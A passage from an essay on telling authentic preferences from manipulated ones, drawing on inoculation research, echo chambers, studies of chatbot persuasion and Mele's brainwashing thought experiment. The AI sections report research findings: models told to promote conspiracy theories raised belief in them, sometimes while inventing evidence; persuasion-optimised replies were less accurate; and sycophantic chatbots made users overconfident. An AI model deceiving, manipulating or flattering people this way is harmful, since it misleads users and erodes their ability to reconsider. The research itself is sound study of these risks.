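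The stakes were also low. A student in the first anchoring experiment could buy at most one product, and the participants in Lund received two cinema vouchers whatever they answered. Selling a house is different, partly because Ruth would probably take more care over it and relatives, neighbours and the solicitor will all give her their opinions. People may well be harder to influence when they expect to live with the result.

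But the interventions were tiny compared with an adviser's weekly visits. Participants in Lund saw each false answer once, spent at most a few minutes on it and then returned to their usual friends and news for a week. Strandberg and colleagues expect that giving people more arguments for the new position would bring them closer to it, but they did not test this. Nobody argued against the altered answers or reworded the statements either, so the experiments don't show whether a planted attitude that lasts a week would also survive an objection.

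## Resistance to counter-argument produced by inoculation and echo chambers

The researchers in Lund didn't try to argue people out of the answers they had accepted. Other psychologists have studied for decades how to make people's views more resistant to argument, and their best-known method is attitude inoculation. A person hears a weakened objection to one of her beliefs, along with a refutation of it, and later resists the full-strength objection better than she otherwise would. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. Most of these studies measured beliefs or attitudes rather than preferences, but Ruth's preference for the flat depends on her beliefs about service charges and resale prices, and anyone arguing against the move would probably start with those.

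### A small dose of the objection

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They chose health beliefs that people held firmly and had never heard anyone attack, such as the belief that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. McGuire compared people with such beliefs to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no defences.

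Students first read or wrote defences of several of these beliefs. A supportive defence gave only reasons in favour, while a refutational defence mentioned objections and answered them. Two days later the students read attacks on the beliefs using the same objections that the refutational defences had answered. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) gives the average levels of belief on a 15-point scale.

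| Treatment | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | 10.22 |

The attack alone lowered belief by about six points. Inoculation prevented roughly 60 per cent of that loss, and the supportive arguments prevented about an eighth of it, which was not statistically significant. When students had read a defence and no attack, however, the supportive arguments produced the strongest belief, at 14.34. Vinson reports that this is called the "paper tiger" effect. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, quotes McGuire's conclusion that the initial strength of a belief is "a very poor indicator of conferred resistance". If the same holds for Ruth, an adviser who only praises the flat will leave her enthusiastic but easy to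 talk out of it. If the adviser also brings up the drawbacks, she may sound less keen but be harder to dissuade.

McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate the exact effect size. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 679 Dutch students, using one belief about the benefits of antibiotics and one about investing in education. The students read either an essay of 700 to 800 words or no essay, then an attack of similar length two to seven days later. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and 2.22 among those who had read no essay.

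So inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss. This slightly overstates its benefit, because reading the objections had somewhat weakened the inoculated students' beliefs before the attack. After the attack, they were only 0.6 points above the students with no defence. The result also varied by topic. On antibiotics, inoculated students lost 1.06 points and untreated students lost 1.40, a difference that chance could explain.

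John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled earlier inoculation experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. Fransen and colleagues report its effect sizes as *f* = 0.21 for inoculation compared with no treatment and *f* = 0.11 compared with supportive arguments. For two groups of equal size, these correspond to differences of about 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations between the group averages. Banas and Rains found that the protection was as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after inoculation, but it faded after two weeks.

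These effects are modest, and far from the 95 per cent pass rate assumed for entrenched preferences in the invented example of the solicitor. But they came from a single text that most people could read in a few minutes. The solicitor's six-week wait would probably outlast the effect of one such text, but it would not outlast the influence of an adviser who can repeat the message at each weekly visit.

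### Objections that nobody rehearsed

The solicitor might hope to overcome the adviser's preparation by finding an objection the adviser had not thought of. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested something similar with 168 students at the University of Illinois. One belief used in the study was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A refutational defence might raise the objections that yearly visits would overload medical facilities and interfere with specialisation, then answer both in detail. The later attack either developed the same two objections or used new ones, for example that regular check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

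Averaged over four health beliefs, students who had read neither a defence nor an attack scored 12.44, and students who had read only an attack scored 9.94. Inoculated students scored 12.16, almost as high as those who had read nothing, when the attack repeated the refuted objections. When the objections were new, they scored 9.96, no better than students with no defence. On this evidence, an unexpected objection could expose a preference that an influencer had only rehearsed. However, students who had read supportive arguments along with the refutations scored about 11.25 against new objections, clearly better than students with no defence.

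This all took place in one two-hour session, which left the students no time to think of their own arguments. In another of McGuire's experiments, which Vinson describes, a week passed between the defence and the attack. The attack alone reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had first read refutations of objections not used in the attack ended at 8.70, which was not significantly different from the result for students who had read refutations of the same objections. Banas and Rains also found the two kinds of refutation equally effective. An unexpected objection may therefore work well soon after the influencer's visit and less well later.

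Refuting one objection can protect a belief against others, perhaps because it prompts people to work out further arguments for the belief, or perhaps because it makes them think less of objections to it. The week-long experiment gathered some evidence on both possibilities, and the evidence that students became more dismissive is stronger. They rated the credibility of the attacking arguments at an average of 53.7 out of 70 without a defence, 45.2 after a defence against the same objections and 46.5 after a defence against different ones. Both drops were statistically significant. Inoculated students also wrote slightly more arguments of their own, and judges rated these slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Vinson doubts the quality ratings because the judges were schoolteachers with no training in assessing arguments.

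McGuire's students did not learn the truth about these objections either. At the end of the Illinois experiment, he told them that the messages had been written "strictly for propaganda purposes" and without necessarily taking the evidence into account.

In that experiment, students who read the refutation after the attack ended up with about the same level of belief as those who had read it before. So if Ruth comes home from the solicitor's office with doubts, the adviser can ask what the solicitor said and answer it on his next visit.

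### How the check can strengthen what it measures

Raising objections, like asking Ruth for her reasons, may strengthen the wish that the solicitor is trying to test. In 2002 the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported several experiments in which people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude. This happened only when they believed the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. The increase in certainty also affected how well the attitude resisted later attacks and how closely people's intentions followed it. Tormala and Petty suggested that when a strong argument fails to change people's minds, they conclude that they have more reason to be sure of their view.

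In later experiments, people became more certain mainly when they had thought carefully about the message and when its source was an expert. A conscientious solicitor creates these conditions, since she is an expert, presents the strongest objections she can find, and gives Ruth time to consider them. If Ruth still wants to move, she may well leave more certain of it than when she arrived, whether the wish was her own or the adviser's.

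Arguing more gently may not avoid the problem. Suppose the solicitor mentions the service charge in passing, Ruth replies that she has budgeted for it, and the solicitor moves on. Ruth has now met a mild objection and an answer to it, which is roughly what McGuire gave his students. She may not feel more certain, but she is better prepared for the next person who brings up the charge.

This affects later checks more than the first one. Ruth's first response still reflects the state she arrived in, but by the time the solicitor repeats the objections six weeks later, or Ruth's daughter raises them over lunch, the solicitor has already helped to strengthen the wish being tested. A second check therefore adds less information than it seems to. If the wish was never Ruth's, the procedure meant to protect her has also made it harder for her to reconsider.

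None of these experiments studied people about to sell a house. Resisting an argument can also leave people less sure of their view if they feel they defended it badly. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty (2008)* reports three experiments suggesting that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant.

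That finding could make matters worse for the solicitor. Zaller and Feldman's interviews suggest that people often have mixed feelings about questions on which they hold real views. An adviser who has spent months removing Ruth's doubts may have given her an unusually one-sided attitude, which the check would then strengthen. A client who sees both sides might become easier to persuade after the same conversation. No experiment has tested this combination, but the possibility is a reason not to assume the check affects everyone alike.

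Objections may work differently when people have to come up with them themselves. In a pilot study, Foster asked psychology students to write arguments against a set of statements, including McGuire's health beliefs. Their opinions moved towards the arguments they had written, and more of them had changed their minds a week later than immediately after writing. They had no opponent to resist, and nobody gave them a refutation. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from the writing.

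### Teaching people to distrust the objector

With inoculation, an influencer has to answer particular objections. He can avoid that work by discrediting the people likely to raise them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how whole communities do this. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear opposing views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same newspapers. In an echo chamber, they may hear opposing views constantly, but they have learned to distrust everyone outside the group and to place great trust in those inside it. Members have to share certain core beliefs, including beliefs about whom to trust.

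Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers by what happens when an outsider supplies the missing information. Exposure to it can burst a bubble. The beliefs in McGuire's experiments were similarly vulnerable. Students agreed with them strongly but had never heard the case against them, and one attack weakened them greatly. An echo chamber can survive the same exposure because its members expect it. If a leader tells his followers that outsiders will call him a fraud because they are corrupt, then when an outsider does so, the followers see his prediction come true and have another reason to trust him. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

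The philosopher Endre Begby calls the underlying technique evidential preemption, in a paper of that name. A speaker makes a claim and warns the hearer that she will come across evidence against it, which he says is misleading or which he says he has already taken into account. When the evidence arrives, she sees no need to become less confident. Begby argues that she need not be reasoning badly. People who accept what someone tells them usually have to trust that person's assessment of the evidence too, since they can rarely assess it themselves. A hearer with good grounds for trusting the speaker therefore has some grounds for trusting his warning. Begby calls the exploitation of this trust epistemic grooming.

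A calculation with invented figures shows how this could work on Ruth. Suppose first that she has no adviser and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that moving would be good for her. She thinks the solicitor is 30 per cent likely to raise a serious objection if the move is good and 90 per cent likely if it is bad. If she treats the objections as independent, each one divides the odds that the move is good by three, so her 70 per cent falls to 44 after the first objection, 21 after the second and 8 after the third.

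Now suppose the adviser speaks to Ruth first. He tells her that solicitors object to every retirement flat, good or bad, because no client ever sues them for advice to stay put. Ruth thinks there is a 60 per cent chance he is right. If he is, she expects each objection with probability 0.95 whatever the merits of the move, so hearing one gives her no evidence either way. If he is wrong, objections count against the move as before.

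Ruth also assumes that a man who is right about solicitors probably knows about flats. She puts the chance that the move is good at 90 per cent if his warning is true and 40 per cent if it is false, which makes 70 per cent overall, the same as before. When the solicitor raises her first objection, it counts against the move to the extent that the warning might be false. But Ruth was more likely to hear an objection if the warning was true (95 per cent) than if it was false (66 per cent), so hearing one also makes her more confident in the warning, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

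| Objections heard | Chance the move is good, without the warning | Chance the move is good, with the warning | Chance the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| One | 44% | 67% | 68% |
| Two | 21% | 67% | 72% |
| Three | 8% | 67% | 74% |

Three objections that would have persuaded Ruth to stay now make almost no difference to her view of the flat, and she trusts the adviser's warning more than when she came in. She applies Bayes' theorem correctly throughout. Any mistake is in the 60 per cent she started with, and whether she had good grounds for it depends on what happened between her and the adviser before the solicitor was involved.

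Better objections would not help much here, since the warning applies to anything a solicitor says. Nguyen therefore thinks that people leave echo chambers mainly by coming to trust outsiders again. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and abandoned the movement through a long friendship with a Jewish fellow student who invited Black to Shabbat dinners. The solicitor has only an appointment or two to win Ruth's trust, and her objections are the ones the adviser told Ruth to expect.

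### Weighing an objection and refusing to weigh it

Resistance to argument is often a sign that someone understands the subject. A doctor who has read the research on vaccine safety should not waver each time a patient repeats a rumour. Public-health campaigners use inoculation to give others some of the same protection, and Fransen and colleagues recommend it for beliefs about vaccination and climate change. Begby also thinks evidential preemption has legitimate uses, because an honest expert's warning about misleading evidence can help a person with a subject too complicated for her to assess alone.

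But inoculation can protect a belief whether or not it is correct. McGuire, for example, used it to protect the belief that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend. Even when inoculation targets false claims, people may avoid a source without getting better at dealing with its claims. In a preregistered experiment on messages from dubious experts, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024, *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*) found that inoculation made people less inclined to consume news from unreliable sources but failed to neutralise the misinformation.

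Two versions of Ruth might both tell the solicitor that the service charge does not put them off. The first has compared it with what she now spends on the roof, the boiler and the gardener, and worked out that she can afford it. The second has learned that solicitors always bring up the charge and has never looked at the figure. If the charge had been twice as high, the first Ruth would have changed her mind and the second would not. An assessor who records only that Ruth held firm will judge both preferences authentic.

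Asking Ruth for her reasons helps to some extent. The second Ruth may have a lot to say about solicitors and very little about the charge. But if the adviser has gone through the objections with her one by one, she will also have a sincere answer about the roof and the boiler. That answer may be a good one. If the charge really does cover repairs that she now pays for herself, the adviser has told her something relevant. The solicitor can check this by reading the contract, and she learns more from checking Ruth's reasons against the facts than from noting that Ruth was unmoved. She could also vary the strength of her objections to see whether Ruth's confidence varies with them, though an adviser who expects this can prepare Ruth for it too.

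Refusing to weigh an objection doesn't prove influence either. Ruth may have talked the move over with her husband years before he died, settled the question then, and grown tired of relatives who keep reopening it. She would cut the solicitor short, as a client trained by the adviser might, even though the decision was her own.

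## Attitudes changed by conversation with AI systems

Chatbots may make it much easier to entrench a preference than it was for Ruth's adviser, who needed months of visits. One company can use chatbots to talk with thousands of people at once. They run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how far such conversations change people's beliefs and political attitudes, in some cases following up with the same people months later.

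### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied conspiracy theories in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* because psychologists often treat them as a standard example of belief that resists evidence. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the participant's evidence and told it to argue against the theory. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

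In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Ratings ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. In a second experiment, which had no follow-ups, the immediate drop was 12.3 points. In the Lund experiments on altered political answers, by contrast, about half of the shift had disappeared within a week.

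The exact figures are provisional. In Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal Science alerted readers to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people, and the accompanying summary still reports a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

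Many of these participants had probably heard objections to their theories before. Their belief weakened when a well-informed opponent answered the particular evidence they relied on, so their earlier steadiness depended partly on the quality of the arguments they had met. The same could be true of Ruth if she holds out against a solicitor who knows little about retirement flats.

However, only 27 per cent of the treatment group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, and people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only about 6 points. The psychologist Robbie Sutton argues in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs which draw people to such theories remain after the conversation. If so, a person might give up one theory and later adopt another. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy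 theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on theories about very recent events, including the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that, in these experiments with 1,514 people, a single conversation may have made participants less susceptible to theories about later events. Similarly, inoculation can protect against objections that people have not rehearsed.

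### The same method used to raise belief

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used similar conversations to push people toward or away from a conspiracy theory. The team included all three researchers from the 2024 study. It recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had rated it between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows how many points belief moved on average.

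| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Another model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other models could raise or lower belief. For GPT-4o, with or without its safeguards, the sizes of the increase and decrease were not statistically different. There was some evidence that large changes in belief may be easier to produce when the model argues for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued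 for it.

Both kinds of conversation also shifted belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. This makes it harder to detect influence by comparing a person's answers on different subjects, because an influencer's argument that shifts related beliefs in the same direction may leave them consistent with each other. The comparison might still work for anchoring, because the anchors in those experiments changed prices but not every related judgment.

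It is unknown whether the raised beliefs would have lasted two months. The researchers did not want to leave people believing something false, so they told everyone in that group that the model had probably misled them. A second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. These experiments therefore can't show whether good influence lasts longer than bad.

The experiments do test whether the changed beliefs survive counter-argument. In the first, the correction lowered the beliefs that had just been raised by 19 points, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started. In the fourth, the researchers gave the correction to both groups. It reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but not the effect of arguing against them. The test therefore appears to have separated bad influence from good.

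The conditions were unusually favourable to the correction, however. The correcting chatbot had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, including the first model's instructions, and the correction came within minutes, after people had read a warning about false information. Ruth's solicitor, by contrast, has no transcript of the adviser's visits and no confession from him. The correcting chatbot's task was also to rebut false claims, so it presumably had less to rebut when people had heard mostly true ones. A determined opponent might have talked those people back into the theory.

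Checking facts also misses influence that uses true statements selectively. Even when GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points. In the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points. An adviser could truthfully tell Ruth that the service charge covers the roof and that the residents he introduced her to are happy, but not mention how long the last three flats took to sell, and everything she then told the solicitor would be correct.

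### How much of the change remains after months

Political attitudes are a harder test of persistence, since people keep hearing the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, agreement was 9.4 percentage points higher than in a control group, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

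Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They first released the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in September. The original experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In three experiments, the models and humans argued for positions on British policy. In the fourth, they asked people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

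| What the conversation changed | Delay before the follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, after an AI argued against it | Two months | No significant loss |
| Political attitudes, after talking to GPT-4o | One month | 36 to 42% of the effect |
| Political attitudes, after talking to an AI | Five to ten months | 14% of the effect |
| Political attitudes, after talking to a human persuader | Five to ten months | 5%, too little to distinguish from none |
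| Donations, after talking to an AI or a canvasser | About four and a half months | No detectable effect |

The models' effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a human.

These figures mostly support the check by waiting. The solicitor's six-week wait is a little longer than the one-month follow-up, when more than half of the effect of a single conversation had gone. A political attitude acquired from one chat with a chatbot would often have weakened by the time an assessor asked again.

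These figures are averages, but an assessor deals with one person at a time. A drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their shift, or that about one person in seven kept all of it while the rest went back to their old view. In the second case, the people who passed a stability check would include some whose attitude came entirely from the chatbot, and their answers would not distinguish them from people who had held it for years.

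It's not clear why the conspiracy effect lasted and the political effects faded. People who drop a conspiracy theory may seldom hear anyone defend it, while voters meet opposing arguments all the time. Or the conspiracy effect may have lasted because the conclusions were mostly true and people could confirm them later. In that case, persistence would be some evidence of good influence. But truth can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models positions from both the left and the right without first judging which were correct, and part of the effect still lasted.

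The experiments also provide little evidence about repeated conversations. Ruth's adviser comes back every week, and many people use a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Until someone tests this, the decay after one conversation is weak evidence about how long the effect would last if an influencer could keep renewing it.

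### Why the better persuaders were not the more accurate ones

If persuasive conversations worked by giving people good reasons, a lasting change of mind might not be a concern. The experiments partly support the idea that they work this way. In the 2025 political experiments, models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence, and 27 per cent more persuasive than when simply instructed to persuade. Techniques such as storytelling or appealing to a person's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

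But the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across all the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised information and 78 per cent when they did not. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose some of the chatbots' replies. For freely available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

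Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. An honest influencer might therefore do nearly as well as a dishonest one. That is reassuring, but it makes an assessor's job harder, because the assessor cannot tell from successful persuasion whether the influencer was honest.

People's own impressions were also a poor guide to whether they had been misled. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. In the first experiment on raising conspiracy beliefs, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and rated the model arguing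 for the theories as more collaborative. So the solicitor would learn little by asking Ruth whether the adviser had been honest with her.

Persuasion of this kind is also cheap. With the reply-choosing method, a small free model became about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, and many small models run on an ordinary laptop. Giving the models personal information about the people they were persuading added only about 0.4 points. The conspiracy conversations did rely on what each participant had written, though the researchers did not measure how much that contributed. However, an influencer who wants the change to last may have to keep talking to people, who would have to keep listening.

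### Greater certainty without a change of mind

An influencer can also entrench a view that someone already has. Chatbots sometimes do this without anyone intending it, because they tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme (cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026).

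*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) proposes that people's confidence could grow without any progress towards the truth. In its experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. Some received feedback that fitted their current guess, and others received feedback that could show the guess was wrong. The paper predicted that confirming feedback would raise people's confidence more, even among those who never found the rule, and that a chatbot with no special instructions would raise it too.

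An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the checks. Suppose Ruth has never met the adviser and is 60 per cent sure that moving would be good for her. She asks a chatbot about the cost, the location and the company she would have. She assumes that it will encourage her on each point with probability 0.8 if the move is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and treats the answers as independent. After one encouraging answer she is 80 per cent sure, after two 91 per cent, and after three 97 per cent. If the chatbot in fact encourages every plan, good or bad, its answers gave her no information and she should still be 60 per cent sure.

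The solicitor then raises her objections, each of which we again assume divides the odds that the move is good by three. Without the chatbot, a single objection would have lowered Ruth's confidence in the move from 60 per cent to 33, and she would probably have stayed in her house. After the chatbot, the same objection lowers it from 97 per cent to 90, and three objections lower it to 51. She passes the check by argument because the chatbot gave her three answers that contained no evidence.

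Some ways of detecting persuasion would miss the chatbot's influence on Ruth. If a persuasive adviser had changed her mind, comparing what she wants now with a record from before they met could reveal it. A record from before she used the chatbot would only confirm that she had always leaned towards moving. Asking her again after six weeks would show the same thing.

It is less clear here than in the adviser's case whether the check has made a mistake. Ruth already wanted to move, and someone could say that the chatbot has only made her surer. But before the conversation she was open to changing her mind, and would have done so on hearing about the service charge. The chatbot made her less open. This matters for theories of autonomy that require such openness, even though she still wants to move.

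Sycophancy may also make people less wary of an AI's influence. In the conspiracy experiments of 2026, people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for the theory was partly agreeing with them. Their trust in AI rose more after that conversation than after one with a model that challenged them. Costello and colleagues suggest that this partial agreement is one reason people found the model arguing for the theory more collaborative.

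### From attitudes to preferences

These experiments measured almost only beliefs and attitudes. Participants said how likely a theory was or how far they agreed with a policy, and few had to choose anything. A belief can change without changing the preference that depends on it. If the adviser persuades Ruth that service charges rarely go up, she may still not want to live in the village.

The donation experiment came closest to measuring a preference, because giving to Save the Children meant keeping less of £1. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about donating gave 21 pence more than people who talked about something else, while canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversation with Claude nor the canvassing had a detectable effect on donations. This is one result about a small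 sum, and the effect may not have lasted because people felt they had already done their share for the charity.

Other evidence also suggests that people's choices do not always match their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, although private belief rose by more than 20. People were apparently more careful about what they would say in public than about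 what they believed. Ruth might be similarly careful about selling a house, which is also a public act.

The effects probably look larger in the laboratory than they would be elsewhere, because participants give the conversations more attention. The researchers paid people to take part, and the political conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about housing policy for that long. An older person who lives alone and likes to talk might well spend longer with a friendly chatbot, but nobody in these studies had that kind of relationship with the model.

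Researchers applied one of the solicitor's three checks in the 2024 conspiracy study and both political studies by asking people again after a delay. In the 2026 conspiracy study, researchers confronted people with counter-arguments, but only straight away. None of the four studies tested whether a person's changed view stayed the same when the same options were described in equivalent ways. The closest evidence comes from 303 people in the 2024 study whose theory resembled an item on a standard questionnaire. Their belief fell by 12 points on that item too, so the change was not tied to the wording of the chatbot's summary. But this analysis compares group averages on two similar statements, so it isn't a framing test like the one with Ruth's 70 and 30 per cent.

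None of these studies tested, after several weeks, whether the remaining attitude change would withstand counterarguments. So nobody knows whether the people whose new attitudes lasted would also keep them when challenged. Those who still held their new political attitude after ten months might have the best answers to objections, or they might not have thought about the subject since.

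## The brainwashed philosopher and tests that look at a preference's history

The chatbot experiments changed people's views only in part, but in a thought experiment we can stipulate a complete change. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* gives a full version of it.

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. After years of thinking about her reasons, Beth believes that long days in the office would destroy the breadth and richness of her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is driven by her unusual ranking of values. A team of brainwashers then gives Beth the same ranking and removes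 every value that competes with it. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done without the brainwashing.

An assessor who knows nothing about the dean could apply the three checks to both women. Six weeks later, both still care most about philosophy. They give the same answer to the objection that they are neglecting their friends, and neither changes her mind when the assessor rewords the choice, so if Ann passes, Beth does too.

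### Why better tests would not help

Ruth's solicitor could improve her three checks by waiting longer, finding harder objections or thinking of cleverer rewordings, but this would not help her distinguish Ann from Beth. The two women have the same present values, so any test whose result depends only on those values is equally likely to pass either of them, even if the assessor can read minds. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however many such tests the assessor adds.

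If Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's is not, then a person's current state of mind does not determine whether her values are authentic. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of authors think of autonomy in this way. This view supports the premise that entrenchment does not by itself make a preference authentic, and it contradicts Frankfurt's claim that the origin of a person's attitudes is irrelevant.

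The women may not be perfect duplicates. The brainwashers changed Beth's values, but she may still remember enjoying her free weekends, and an assessor could notice that these memories fit badly with what she now wants. The mismatch would be weak evidence of brainwashing, since anyone who has changed direction in life remembers wanting other things. The brainwashers could also replace her memories. In another thought experiment, Mele imagines scientists who give a newly conscious person someone else's entire psychology, including false memories.

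The story helps separate what tests can detect from what makes a preference authentic. It is not evidence that anyone could do this to a real person. Much of the debate about it also concerns moral responsibility, meaning whether Beth deserves praise or blame for what she does, and that question may have a different answer from the one about authenticity.

### Mele's condition on compelled values

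On historical accounts, Beth's new values are not her own because of how she got them. Mele set out a detailed version in 1995. A person is compelled to have a value, in his sense, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. She is not compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself, as a smoker might by paying a hypnotist to put her off cigarettes. She is also not compelled if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support the value, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable and came from bypassing she did not arrange.

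The exception for supporting attitudes allows a person to make a planted desire her own. Suppose subliminal advertising makes a woman want to give money to charity. If she already cared about people in need, that concern supports the new desire, so the desire can be hers even if she resents the advertising. Beth approves of her new devotion, but only by the standards the brainwashers gave her. Her old values ranked philosophy well below other things and would not have supported her new way of life.

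The main argument for a historical account is that the two women have the same present values, so if people are right to judge them differently, only the past can explain the difference. The judgment is more compelling when the manipulation reverses what someone has made of herself. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become that way. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. It is easy to feel that she is not responsible for what she does. A defender of the historical account can explain this feeling by saying that her old character was partly her own achievement and someone else destroyed it.

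In the same article, Mele defends a narrower condition about responsibility. A person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, which she did not consent to and is not to blame for, suddenly and radically changed them.
4. As a result, she either cannot bring herself to act otherwise or could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

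The four clauses describe one way to lose responsibility, so a person who does not meet all of them may still lack it for another reason.

Ruth's adviser would probably meet neither of Mele's conditions. He talks to her, so he mostly works through her ability to weigh reasons rather than bypassing it. He also takes months, and her dislike of the stairs supports the wish he has encouraged. An influencer who uses a chatbot could say much the same. Mele's conditions give a clear answer about brainwashing, but the solicitor is concerned with influence that looks more like ordinary conversation.

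### The case for accepting Beth's new values

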